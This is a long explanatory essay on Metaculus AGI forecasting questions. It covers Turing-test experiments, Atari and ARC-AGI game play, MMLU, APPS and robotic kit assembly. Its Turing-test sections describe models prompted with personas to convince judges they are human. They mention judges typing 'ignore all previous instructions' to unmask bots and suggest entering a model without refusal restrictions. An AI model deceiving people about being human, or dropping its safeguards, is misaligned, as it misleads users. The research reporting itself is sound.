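Metaculus' administrators have clarified that a program that can only keep up pleasant small talk should not pass, because they infer from transcripts of past contests that the judges may ask hard questions.

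The essay on the Silver Prize argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. An exam may not include a question that exposes a model's weakness, but a judge can search for that weakness. In the 2018 format, a program had to withstand a total of 100 minutes of questioning from four judges.

The essay also points out that a program can fail by being too capable. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. Most people wouldn't know, so an exact answer would suggest that the judge is talking to a machine. A model trained on most of the web therefore has to avoid giving such answers, though according to the essay, developers could probably train it to do this fairly easily.

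The essay's author had played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chat for two minutes and then guess whether their partner was a person or a bot. The author found that two minutes were typically enough to tell, but *Who are you?* (2026) reports that the game's more than 1.5 million players were right in only 60% of games against a bot. This difference suggests that a practised judge is much harder to fool than an average one, which supports the author's argument.

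In May 2023 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that one system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. According to the essay, it was hard to imagine how a system could meet the conversation criterion by then. The question was still open after July 2024.

### The experiment with GPT-4.5

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at UC San Diego, released their results as a preprint in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test.

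The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. The judge used a split screen to message a person on one side and an AI system on the other. After at most five minutes, the judge said which was human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

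The main candidates were GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen gave each of them one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They then ran the experiment on new participants, so chance in the selection can't explain the results.

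For comparison, the study included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If judges could not recognise ELIZA as the machine, their verdicts on the better systems would mean little.

The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. A system that judges could not distinguish from people would win about 50%.

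| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient when there are few games, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 42% of its 76 games against Prolific judges, but that was not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both models passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5 didn't need the lenient rule, since it won significantly more than half its games in each group.

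GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is odd, because a system that was impossible to distinguish from a person would have won half the time. Reversing the judges' verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of games. The conversations therefore contained clues that the judges misread, perhaps because they did not expect a machine to be shy and use slang. Judges who knew about the persona could probably learn to do better.

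The judges mostly asked about things that language models do easily. They made small talk about the other party's day or job in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best said something bizarre or typed an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few judges tried this. These tricks may have worked, or the people who thought of them may simply have been better judges.

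Judges also tended to be right when they chose as human the party who did not know something that any AI should know, so Worswick's problem with the population of Norway remained. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes that people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Results with the basic prompt, which gave the models no character to play, support him. GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it was vastly more capable at almost everything else.

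### Longer and stricter tests

Jones and Bergen responded to the objection that five minutes is too short by running a 15-minute version, in which nobody could end a game early. In this version, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested its successor, GPT-5, alongside Llama 3.1. UC San Diego says that models also passed as human in the 15-minute conversations, but gives no win rates for them.

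Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object less to the length of the games than to the participants' motivation and instructions. They point out that in the first two experiments, people switched between judging and being judged, nobody checked that they had understood the rules, and nobody paid them extra for a correct verdict. The judges mistook even ELIZA for a human in almost a quarter of its games.

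Rahimov and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. Each participant had only one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. If the judge identified the machine, both people's pay rose from $0.50 to $1.00, so the other person had a reason to help the judge. The language model failed this test, although it had passed an easier version in which people chatted with it alone for two minutes. The stricter test lasted five minutes, the same as Jones and Bergen's, so judges do not necessarily need more time to catch a machine.

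Rahimov and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025 in which judges nearly always identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten conversations of about seven minutes, and the judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the first result to the longer conversations, but the models were also older. GPT-4o, a newer model than either, lost 79% of its five-minute games when it had no persona.

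A test in Finland in May 2026 used a newer model and allowed more time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. To avoid the complaint that a model passes because of the persona researchers write for it, they gave GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own prompt.

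The judges did no better than chance. In 36 games, they identified the human 17 times, chose the machine 16 times, and were too unsure for their verdict to count in the other three. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than a Loebner final, but a judge asked only about five questions on average. Much of the time presumably went on typing and waiting, since everyone was judging one game while answering questions in another. The software also prompted the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

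The sample was also small. The model would have met the researchers' standard for passing even if the judges had been right in 23 of the 36 games, or 64%.

When the judges relied on style, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models.

### Whether GPT-4.5 met the criterion

The case for GPT-4.5 starts with its win rate. The silver medal required a program to fool half the judges, and GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled almost three-quarters of them in the same arrangement of one judge, one person and one machine. The conversations lasted five minutes, as in the 2008 finals. The judges were untrained, but Rahimov and colleagues note that critics of the Loebner Prize also complained about untrained judges and their quick decisions, and it would be odd to demand better judges than the contest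 had.

Some people also defend the five-minute limit by appealing to Turing. In a forum discussion titled *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter thought it fair to let Turing define the term and concluded that AI had probably passed. But *Who are you?* points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% were part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his standard for passing. In any case, the weak question refers to the Loebner Prize.

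The case against GPT-4.5 is that the contest had become harder by the time the question's author referred to it. A judge in 2018 had five times as long as one in the 2025 experiment. The essay on the Silver Prize describes the judges as experts, which contradicts the critics, and the contest's record suggests that they were at least harder to fool than students and Prolific workers. At its win rate of 23%, ELIZA would have fooled at least two of four judges in nearly a quarter of contests. Yet the Loebner Prize ran for almost three decades, with better programs than ELIZA, and none won silver. Larger panels, like the one in 2008, explain some of these failures but probably not all.

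The administrators' clarification that judges may ask hard questions also counts against GPT-4.5. Judges in the experiment tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games, so the results show little about how the model would cope with a judge who did so throughout.

The meaning of "reliably" is harder to settle. GPT-4.5 won consistently with one persona and lost consistently without it, but this seems a weak objection to calling its pass reliable, because the criterion doesn't forbid prompts and programmers also designed the Loebner entries to imitate people. A better objection is that a reliable pass should hold up against different kinds of judges. Llama 3.1 with the persona won 65% of its games against Prolific workers but 45% against undergraduates, who asked more logic and mathematics questions. GPT-4.5 did well against both groups, but neither group was practised at detecting machines.

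GPT-4.5 probably met the criterion if a test like the 2008 finals is enough. The stricter and more natural reading requires a test like the last finals with judges, and nobody has shown that GPT-4.5 passed one. The later tests make it more plausible that a current model could pass, but it is unclear whether anyone has given practised judges 25 minutes with one. Such a test would still be far easier than the two-hour tests some other forecasting questions require.

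### Metaculus question 73

Another Metaculus question, number 73, is about the same milestone, and its resolution would be a useful precedent. In December 2024, three months before Jones and Bergen released their results, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. It had already closed to new forecasts and was waiting for a resolution. It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved it since, or how.

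The 41 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) predicted a median gap of 1.3 years between a pass and AGI. If the GPT-4.5 result of March 2025 counts as the pass, those 1.3 years ended in July 2026.

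## The Atari criterion and the question's present status

The weak question's conversation criterion is hard to judge because it refers to a contest that no longer exists. The Atari criterion is more exact. A system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. For years, language models that did well on exams could not do this. In September 2026, the investor Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, playing through the game's third level. Krug doubted that the run met the criterion's detailed terms, and the question was still open in October 2026.

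### Why the game is hard to learn

The player steers a treasure hunter called Panama Joe through a maze of underground rooms. TASVideos' page on the Commodore 64 version of *Montezuma's Revenge* lists bouncing and rolling skulls, spiders, fire, and chains that vanish and reappear. Joe can jump and climb but hardly fight, and he dies if he touches an enemy. To reach the treasure, he has to find keys and unlock doors.

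In the first room of the Atari version, the player can see a key. To reach it, Joe has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down a second ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. One badly timed jump kills him, and the player scores nothing until Joe touches the key.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is close to the worst case for reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with random moves and gradually repeats whatever earned it points, sometimes over millions of games. That works well in *Breakout*, where a paddle moving at random will eventually hit the ball. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random moves almost never complete the whole sequence needed to score, so the program has nothing to repeat. DeepMind's DQN, which in 2015 learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, averaged zero points on this one after the equivalent of about 38 days of play.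 A human tester averaged more than 4,000.

### The programs that beat it

Researchers made progress by giving programs extra reward for reaching screens they had rarely seen, so exploring was rewarded even when the score stayed at zero. In 2016 a DeepMind program with such a bonus reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while the same program without it reached two. By 2018 an OpenAI program occasionally found all 24. The weak question's figure of 24 rooms probably comes from this research, where the number of rooms found was already a common measure of progress.

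Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber announced in late 2018, addressed a different weakness in earlier programs, which would reach a promising spot, die, and fail to get back to it. Go-Explore kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to one by restoring a saved state in the emulator (the software that imitates the console), and explored from there. In a second phase, the researchers trained a network to follow the best routes even when small random changes disturbed the game. Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points. When the researchers supplied facts about the game, such as which room Joe was in and how many keys he held, it averaged more than 650,000.

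DeepMind's Agent57 followed in March 2020, two months after the weak question opened. It averaged about 9,400 points without restoring saved states, far below Go-Explore's score but roughly twice the human benchmark. It was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection.

The Atari criterion links to an older Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with forecasters estimating June 2019. Someone who read only the headlines in the spring of 2020 might have thought that the Atari criterion was the closest to being met.

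### What 100 hours allows

The 100-hour limit on playing time rules out all of these programs. The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. DQN scored zero after 200 million frames, about nine times the limit. Go-Explore's runs took billions of frames, and even one billion is 46 times the limit. To beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames on its slowest game, which is about 3,700 times the limit, or 42 years of continuous play. A more efficient successor in 2022 cut this to 390 million frames, still 18 times the limit.

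None of the Atari-playing systems could hold a conversation or sit an exam. DeepMind trained a separate Agent57 network for each game, so the one that played *Montezuma's Revenge* could not play *Breakout*. GPT-3, from the same spring, could write passable prose but could not process images. In 2020, the abilities on the checklist were spread across very different systems.

On Manifold's "weak AGI" market, one trader claimed that AI had met every requirement except passing the Turing test and having a single system do all the tasks. Another answered that *Montezuma's Revenge* "is not solved to this degree". The second trader was right, because beating the game after decades of practice doesn't meet a 100-hour limit.

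A third trader, who works on language processing, explained why a chatbot would make a poor controller for a robot. A language task has many acceptable answers, but when a model controls movement, a slight imprecision can give a wildly wrong result. Similarly, a model can correctly identify that Joe should jump over the skull, but Joe still dies if it presses the button a few frames late.

### Operator and the ladder

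By January 2025 OpenAI had an agent called Operator that used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. koratkar (2025) tested it that month and published the results as *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*.

The test replaced the Atari game with a much simpler platform game, because Operator's vision was too poor for the original. Operator read text on a screen almost perfectly but struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. koratkar used another AI model to write the simpler game, with shapes that Operator could recognise. Operator had to get a black square up a ladder and into a green circle.

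Operator identified the hazards and worked out a vaguely described "grapple" tool without help, but it had trouble with the ladder. After trying for seven minutes, it reported that neither the tool nor the ladder had worked and asked whether it should try something else. It kept drifting left and falling off, and when it did climb, it could not tell that it was rising. It won only after koratkar told it to keep pressing "up" until it got a message that it had reached the top.

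koratkar still concluded that the Atari criterion was "now satisfied per its original intention", because Operator had corrected its mistakes, tried new strategies and acted on advice. On this view, the remaining problems were eyesight and dexterity, which better engineering would fix.

But the criterion requires the system to learn from "just visual inputs and standard controls", so vision and motor control are a large part of the test. Operator also failed to learn the most important fact about the ladder from the screen, and a person had to tell it. koratkar admits that the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond Operator. The experiment does show that the difficulty had changed since DQN. Operator understood the task from the start, which DQN never did, but couldn't carry it out.

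Expert opinion was still pessimistic in the spring of 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported on a paper by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues. They wrote that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They also argued that programs trained by trial and error become very good at one game but can break down when the game's design changes slightly.

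### The run of September 2026

Krug's video shows Astra playing through level 3. This is a stronger result than the criterion seems to need, since the 24 rooms are those of a single level, and later levels of the Atari version largely repeat the third. (The Commodore 64 version is longer. According to TASVideos, it has nine pyramids, each with more enemies, traps and dark rooms than the last.)

The game stayed paused while Astra reasoned about its next move. Astra thinks too slowly to dodge a rolling skull, so without the pauses it would presumably have died in the first room. Other people have also paused the game in their runs with Astra. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes one such run by a user called CozyBlaze, in which Astra finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, for $571 in usage fees.

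Pausing is the most obvious objection to Krug's run, but I don't think the wording supports it very well.

The criterion allows "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which most naturally limits how much of the game a system experiences, however long it thinks between moves. The emulator also waited for DQN and Agent57 to choose each move. A strict judge could object that a game that waits for the player is easier than the one people play, but the criterion doesn't require the system to react at human speed.

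### The other conditions

It is harder to check whether Astra relied only on visual input. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. A harness can supply screenshots alone, or it can also read Joe's position and the room number from the console's memory, as the stronger version of Go-Explore did. Reading memory would break the rule about visual inputs, but a video of the screen looks the same either way. Settling this would require the harness's code or a log of what it sent to the model.

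A judge could use the same log to check whether Astra used the standard controls, a joystick and one button. A harness might let a model specify that Joe should run right for exactly twelve frames and then jump. No human is that precise, but these moves still use the standard controls, so a judge could reasonably accept them. Restoring a saved position after each death would be a clearer violation, since the console had no such control.

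The video also has to show Astra visiting all 24 rooms of the first level. The rooms form a pyramid with the treasure in a bottom corner, and a player can reach it without visiting all of them. Finishing three levels therefore doesn't prove that Astra explored every room, so somebody would have to count the rooms in the video.

The 100-hour limit looks easy to meet, because a competent player gets through three levels in a small fraction of that time, but it is harder to decide which play counts. Any failed attempts before the filmed one should count, and so should any practice during Astra's training. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained Astra on this game. If it did, Astra could have used up the 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames, before Krug started.

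The requirement that the system "learn" the game is harder to assess. People have been publishing maps and walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* for decades, and the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes some of them. If Astra's training data included the locations of the keys, it may have played the game without showing that it can learn it.

The wording somewhat supports a lenient reading, because the original SAT criterion explicitly limited the number of exams in the training data and the Atari criterion has no such limit. The author evidently thought about prior exposure and restricted it only for the exam. A person who had read the game's manual would also seem to qualify. A strict judge could still read "based on just visual inputs" to mean that everything the system knows about the game must come from the screen, but the phrase more likely refers to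 what the system receives while it plays.

A model can also explain a game's rules and still fail to apply them. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) makes this observation and describes Astra's win at *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult dungeon game that Kenny had watched other models struggle with in January. Astra wrote its own harness, was allowed to consult the game's source code, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. It had far more help than a half-remembered walkthrough would give, yet it still lost twice. *NetHack* waits for the player's next move, so the win is weak evidence about whether a model can time its moves. Kenny also published the runs, and the game took place on a public server that keeps its own record. Similar evidence would settle several of the doubts about Krug's video.

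The best evidence that Astra can learn a game comes from games it cannot have read about. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its makers keep some of them off the web for testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a harness that let the model carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand.

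These results show that the claim by Togelius and his colleagues that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unseen game no longer holds. They also make it likely that Astra could have learned *Montezuma's Revenge* without help from the web, at least with the game paused. They don't show that it did so in Krug's run, and a judge who interprets "learn" strictly might want to see it play a version with the rooms rearranged.

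### Where the question stands

Metaculus still listed the weak question as open in October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and no resolution date. It is unclear whether anyone has formally asked the question's author and his two experts to rule on Krug's run.

Even a favourable ruling on the game would not be enough, because one system has to meet all four criteria. Mollick listed a different model for each of the other three. Astra would very likely pass the SAT criterion and probably the Winograd one, but the conversation criterion is less certain. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 did well against untrained judges, but their results do not automatically carry over to Astra. Someone would have to test Astra itself, or OpenAI would have to state credibly that it could pass.

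Forecasters seem to have taken the events of the summer and autumn seriously. The table compares the question on two dates, using the middle half of the combined forecast as the range.

| | 20 June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 23 June 2028 | 3 September 2027 |
| Middle half of the forecast | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| Comments | 617 | 682 |

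The median moved more than nine months earlier in about four months. Krug's video was only one of several possible causes, as Astra and its ARC-AGI-3 scores came out in the same month as the video.

The October range starts on 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the forecast fell before a date that had already passed while the question was still open. Some of this probably comes from old forecasts that nobody has updated. But betting on a past date can also be sensible, because if the voters ruled next spring that Astra had met the criteria in September 2026, the question would resolve to September.

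Doubts about the game are a weaker explanation for the other half of the forecast, which falls after September 2027. In November 2025, the 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by about the end of April 2026. That limit is far tighter than 100 hours. Yet in Metaculus' June figures, the median for the weak question was two years away. The two groups of forecasters may have disagreed, and the question about the game may have allowed a specialised program. But the late dates also make sense if many forecasters expected a capable system to exist well before anyone ran a single system through all four tests.

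## The stricter Metaculus question on "general AI"

The weak question's exam, pronoun puzzles and video game are narrow tests, and a developer could train one model specifically for all of them. The strong question, which Metaculus opened on 23 August 2020, uses broader and harder tests. Matthew Barnett, who wrote it, required only tasks that at least some humans could complete, even if a typical graduate would not find them easy.

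### The four criteria

To count as a "general AI", a single system has to be able to do all of these things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send each other text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- average at least 90% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects;
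- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard), a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The unified-system clause is almost the same as the weak question's, with the model car in place of the video game.

The conversation test is much harder than the short, text-only ones that GPT-4.5 passed. In a two-hour test, a judge could send a photo of a messy kitchen, ask what the cook was making, and ask again an hour later to see whether the answer had changed. The criterion doesn't specify a number of judges or a pass mark. Metaculus' administrators decide whether the test was well designed. One successful demonstration is enough, even though the system is supposed to pass "reliably".

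A hostile judge can also try to identify a chatbot by requesting something that developers train chatbots to refuse, such as a vicious insult, and seeing whether the reply sounds like a company policy. A model caught this way would have been identified by a restriction, not by a lack of ability. Developers who wanted to pass the test could presumably enter a version without the restriction.

### How the text changed

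The MMLU paper came out in September 2020, about two weeks after the question opened, and APPS followed in May 2021. The robot criterion mentions a "circa-2021" model kit. So someone must have rewritten at least part of the criteria after forecasting began, although Metaculus strongly discourages this. It is unclear what the original text required instead.

A later edit made the question easier. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) listed two conditions for MMLU, an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. Copies of the page from 26 February 2026 (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus Question*) and March 2026 (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus AGI Question*) include only the 90% average.

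A Manifold market mirrors the strong question and is supposed to resolve by the same criteria, but its description still includes the 75% minimum that Metaculus dropped. Traders who read only that description would be betting on an outdated condition. For example, a model that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would pass on Metaculus and appear to fail on Manifold.

### The exam in 57 subjects

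Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues compiled nearly 16,000 four-choice questions for MMLU, on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. According to Epoch AI's *MMLU*, many of the questions require remembering facts, applying definitions or light reasoning, much like those on an ordinary standardised test.

Random guessing scores 25%, and crowd workers without special expertise scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on top test-takers' results in the underlying exams and educated guesses where they had no data. The estimate describes a panel of specialists, with a doctor for the medical questions and a lawyer for the legal ones. Probably no individual could average 90% across all 57 subjects, which doesn't fit well with the question's claim that at least some humans could complete every task.

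The best score in the original paper was less than 50%. Four years later, models had passed 90%.

| Date | System | Average on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 92.3% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach 90% on MMLU. Google had it work through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual method, in which a model sees five worked examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. The Metaculus question forbids repeated attempts on APPS but not on MMLU.

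OpenAI's o1-preview score comes from CodeSOTA's *MMLU*, and the GPT-4.1 score from TAAFT's *MMLU*. Both sites collect other people's results, so they are weaker evidence than a developer's own report. But together they make it fairly safe to say that general-purpose models had met this criterion, as currently worded, by about the end of 2024.

The old minimum of 75% in every subject was harder to meet, partly because MMLU's answer key is wrong in places. In 2024 Aryo Gema and his colleagues rechecked a sample of the questions by hand. They estimated that 6.5% of all the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one right answer. In virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

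On a 100-question exam with that error rate, a virologist could rely on matching the key on only the 43 sound questions, so to reach 75% she would also need to match it on 32 of the 57 flawed ones. Language models typically scored under 60% on virology even when their overall averages were close to 90%. This may be why someone removed the minimum, though the copies of the page include no explanation for the change. If so, the edit fixed a real defect, because the old rule partly tested whether a model could reproduce the key's mistakes.

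Because of these errors, even a system that knew every subject perfectly would be guaranteed only about 93.5%, plus any points it got on the flawed questions. The pass mark is therefore close to the top of the useful range, and a two-point gap between leading models means little. TAAFT labels the test largely saturated and possibly contaminated.

A smaller ambiguity is how to calculate the average. The criterion requires a mean "across all tasks", which suggests that every subject counts equally. Many published scores instead count every question equally, and professional law alone supplies about 11% of the test questions. A model that is weak at law would therefore score higher if subjects counted equally.

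Metaculus has also asked about this exam separately, in *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020). That question was still open in November 2025, with a median of 5 January 2026, even though models had been averaging over 90% for more than a year. Perhaps it, too, set a minimum score for each subject.

### The programming problems

APPS contains 10,000 problems from coding websites, at three levels of difficulty. Each describes a task in ordinary English, and the model has to write a program that performs it. The strong question uses a version of the score that counts a program only if it gives the right output in every one of the problem's test cases.

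The model also gets only one try at each problem, whereas many published coding results count a problem as solved if any of several attempts works. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any one try would score 50% with one try, but about 97% with five.

The 90% bar was very high when APPS came out in May 2021. No model in the paper solved even 1% of the interview-level problems. GPT-3 solved 0.03% of them, or one problem out of 3,000.

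Ånestrand reports that a system using GPT-4 had scored 22%, and guesses that OpenAI's later model o3 would exceed 50%. The guess relies on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. GPT-4 had also scored about 22% on that test, and o3 had scored 71.7%. This is a reasonable way to estimate a missing score, but the two tests are quite different, and one model's matching scores don't show that scores on the two tests rise together.

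The gap exists because developers had mostly stopped using APPS. By early 2025, according to Ånestrand, most of the best models had no published score on either APPS or MMLU. It is unclear whether anyone has published an APPS score for a leading model of 2026. Such a model would almost certainly do far better than GPT-4, but reaching 90% would depend on the quality of the problems as well as the model.

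When DeepMind researchers inspected a sample of programs that had passed every APPS test case for a problem, they found that about 60% were wrong. The test cases had missed the mistakes, which raises scores. Some other problems have several valid answers but a checker that accepts only one, so a correct program can fail, which lowers scores. If this second flaw affects more than a tenth of the interview-level problems, an excellent programmer would fail the criterion.

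### What the model car demands

Jody Scheckter won the 1979 Formula One championship in a Ferrari 312 T4. A 1:8 scale model of the car is a little over half a metre long. The criterion links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells such models in instalments, each with a few parts and instructions.

To build one, a robot would have to spend hours matching pictures to parts, choosing the right screw from several similar ones, and holding pieces in line while it tightened the screws without stripping the threads. A mistake in the suspension might not show until the wheels went on much later, and the robot would then have to work out what had gone wrong.

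Even people don't always get a good result by following the instructions. In *LARGE SCALE MODEL BUILD THREAD*, a hobbyist discussion of another large Ferrari kit, one builder made adjustable suspension parts from scratch, and another cut a part to correct the front alignment. The criterion requires only "satisfactory" assembly, so a robot wouldn't need to make or modify parts like this.

Robots have done some of these things separately. In 2025 researchers at the National University of Singapore presented Manual2Skill, in which a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, identifies which parts join from the pictures in a furniture manual. A second program estimates how the parts fit together, and a third plans the robot's movements. The robot assembled several pieces of IKEA furniture, which have fewer and larger parts than the Ferrari. Because the system consists of separate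 programs, it would also have trouble meeting the unified-system clause.

Later that year Generalist, a robotics company, showed a pair of robot arms copying small Lego structures that a person had just built. The task takes precise finger movements, but Lego bricks click into alignment, and the robot copied structures of a handful of bricks instead of following a manual.

Forecasts for similar tasks suggest that robots were still some way from assembling a full kit. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) shows a median of March 2027 for a robot that can match a kindergartner at Lego. In June 2026, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected this in August 2030. They listed millimetre-scale work with several components at once as the main cause of delay, and two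 new robot models from April 2026, by Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind, as reasons it might come sooner. A computer has fewer parts than the Ferrari, and most of them are made to slot together, but the computer question also requires the robot to be on sale.

### Intelligence or hardware

The robot criterion judges a system "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so developers can choose whatever arms and grippers they like. This partly answers the objection that the criterion doesn't test intelligence at all, since even a brilliant system would fail with clumsy hands. Two arms bolted to a workbench would be enough to build a model car, so developers don't need a humanoid robot. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant says that humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace human workers, though Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress,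 disputes part of this.

A good way to test whether hardware or control is the obstacle is to have a person operate the robot's arms remotely. If she can build the car, the arms are good enough, and an AI system lacks the ability to control them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed that people could use fairly cheap remote-controlled arms to thread a cable tie and fit a chain and belt. Nobody seems to have tried building the Ferrari this way, and some of its screws may be too small. Still, these results suggest that control is a bigger obstacle than hardware.

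Whether controlling a robot counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. To build the car, a system has to understand space and cause and effect, and notice and recover from its mistakes. It can't fake these abilities by reciting text from its training data. But a person paralysed from the neck down couldn't build the car either, and is obviously intelligent. An AI system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't steer a robot arm would also fail the strong question, yet it would change the economy enormously.

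The creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* took this view. He wanted to predict human-level intelligence "mentally, not physically". After reading the strong question's criteria, he decided he wanted even stronger criteria, but without the robot.

The robot criterion tests more than hardware, but it can dominate the forecast. A system has to meet all four conditions, so the question cannot resolve to a date before the last of them becomes achievable. If a forecaster gives each of the other three a 90% chance of being met by 2029 but the robot only a 30% chance, she cannot give the full list more than 30%. Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2026, with a median of 8 November 2030, about three years after the weak question's. Many forecasters may have based their dates mostly on when they expect a robot to meet the criterion.

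As with the Atari game, the date may also include a delay before anyone bothers to try, especially since the companies with the best language models don't necessarily make robots. The words "or the equivalent" help a little, because a demonstration with a comparable kit would count. The rule that lets the author and two experts resolve the question on their own judgement also helps a little.

### The same question with a game instead of a robot

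In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament on existential risks. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, and 89 experts in AI and other fields. The tournament's question on "advanced AI" used almost the same list of tests as the Metaculus question. It kept the two-hour adversarial conversation, the questions from diverse fields and the interview-level APPS problems, but replaced the robot's model-car task with *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours or less. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the results.

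| Group | Number of forecasters | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Hadshar describes this question as weaker than the strong Metaculus question. That makes sense if assembling a model car is harder than playing an Atari game, although neither list of requirements includes everything on the other. When the tournament ended on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the strong question was 2040. The superforecasters therefore expected the easier list to be met 20 years later than Metaculus users expected for the harder one.

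The teams' explanations show why people who saw the same evidence disagreed so much. Hadshar reports that a few members of one team expected AI to meet the criteria within about a decade because of the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others on the team pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. Another argument for later dates was that progress might slow near the end, making the last part the hardest. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' median dates by 38% but widened that of the AI experts by 35%, though with nine experts, one or two people could account for the widening.

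The tournament couldn't wait until 2060 to score forecasts, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't penalize anyone for a mistake the whole group shares.

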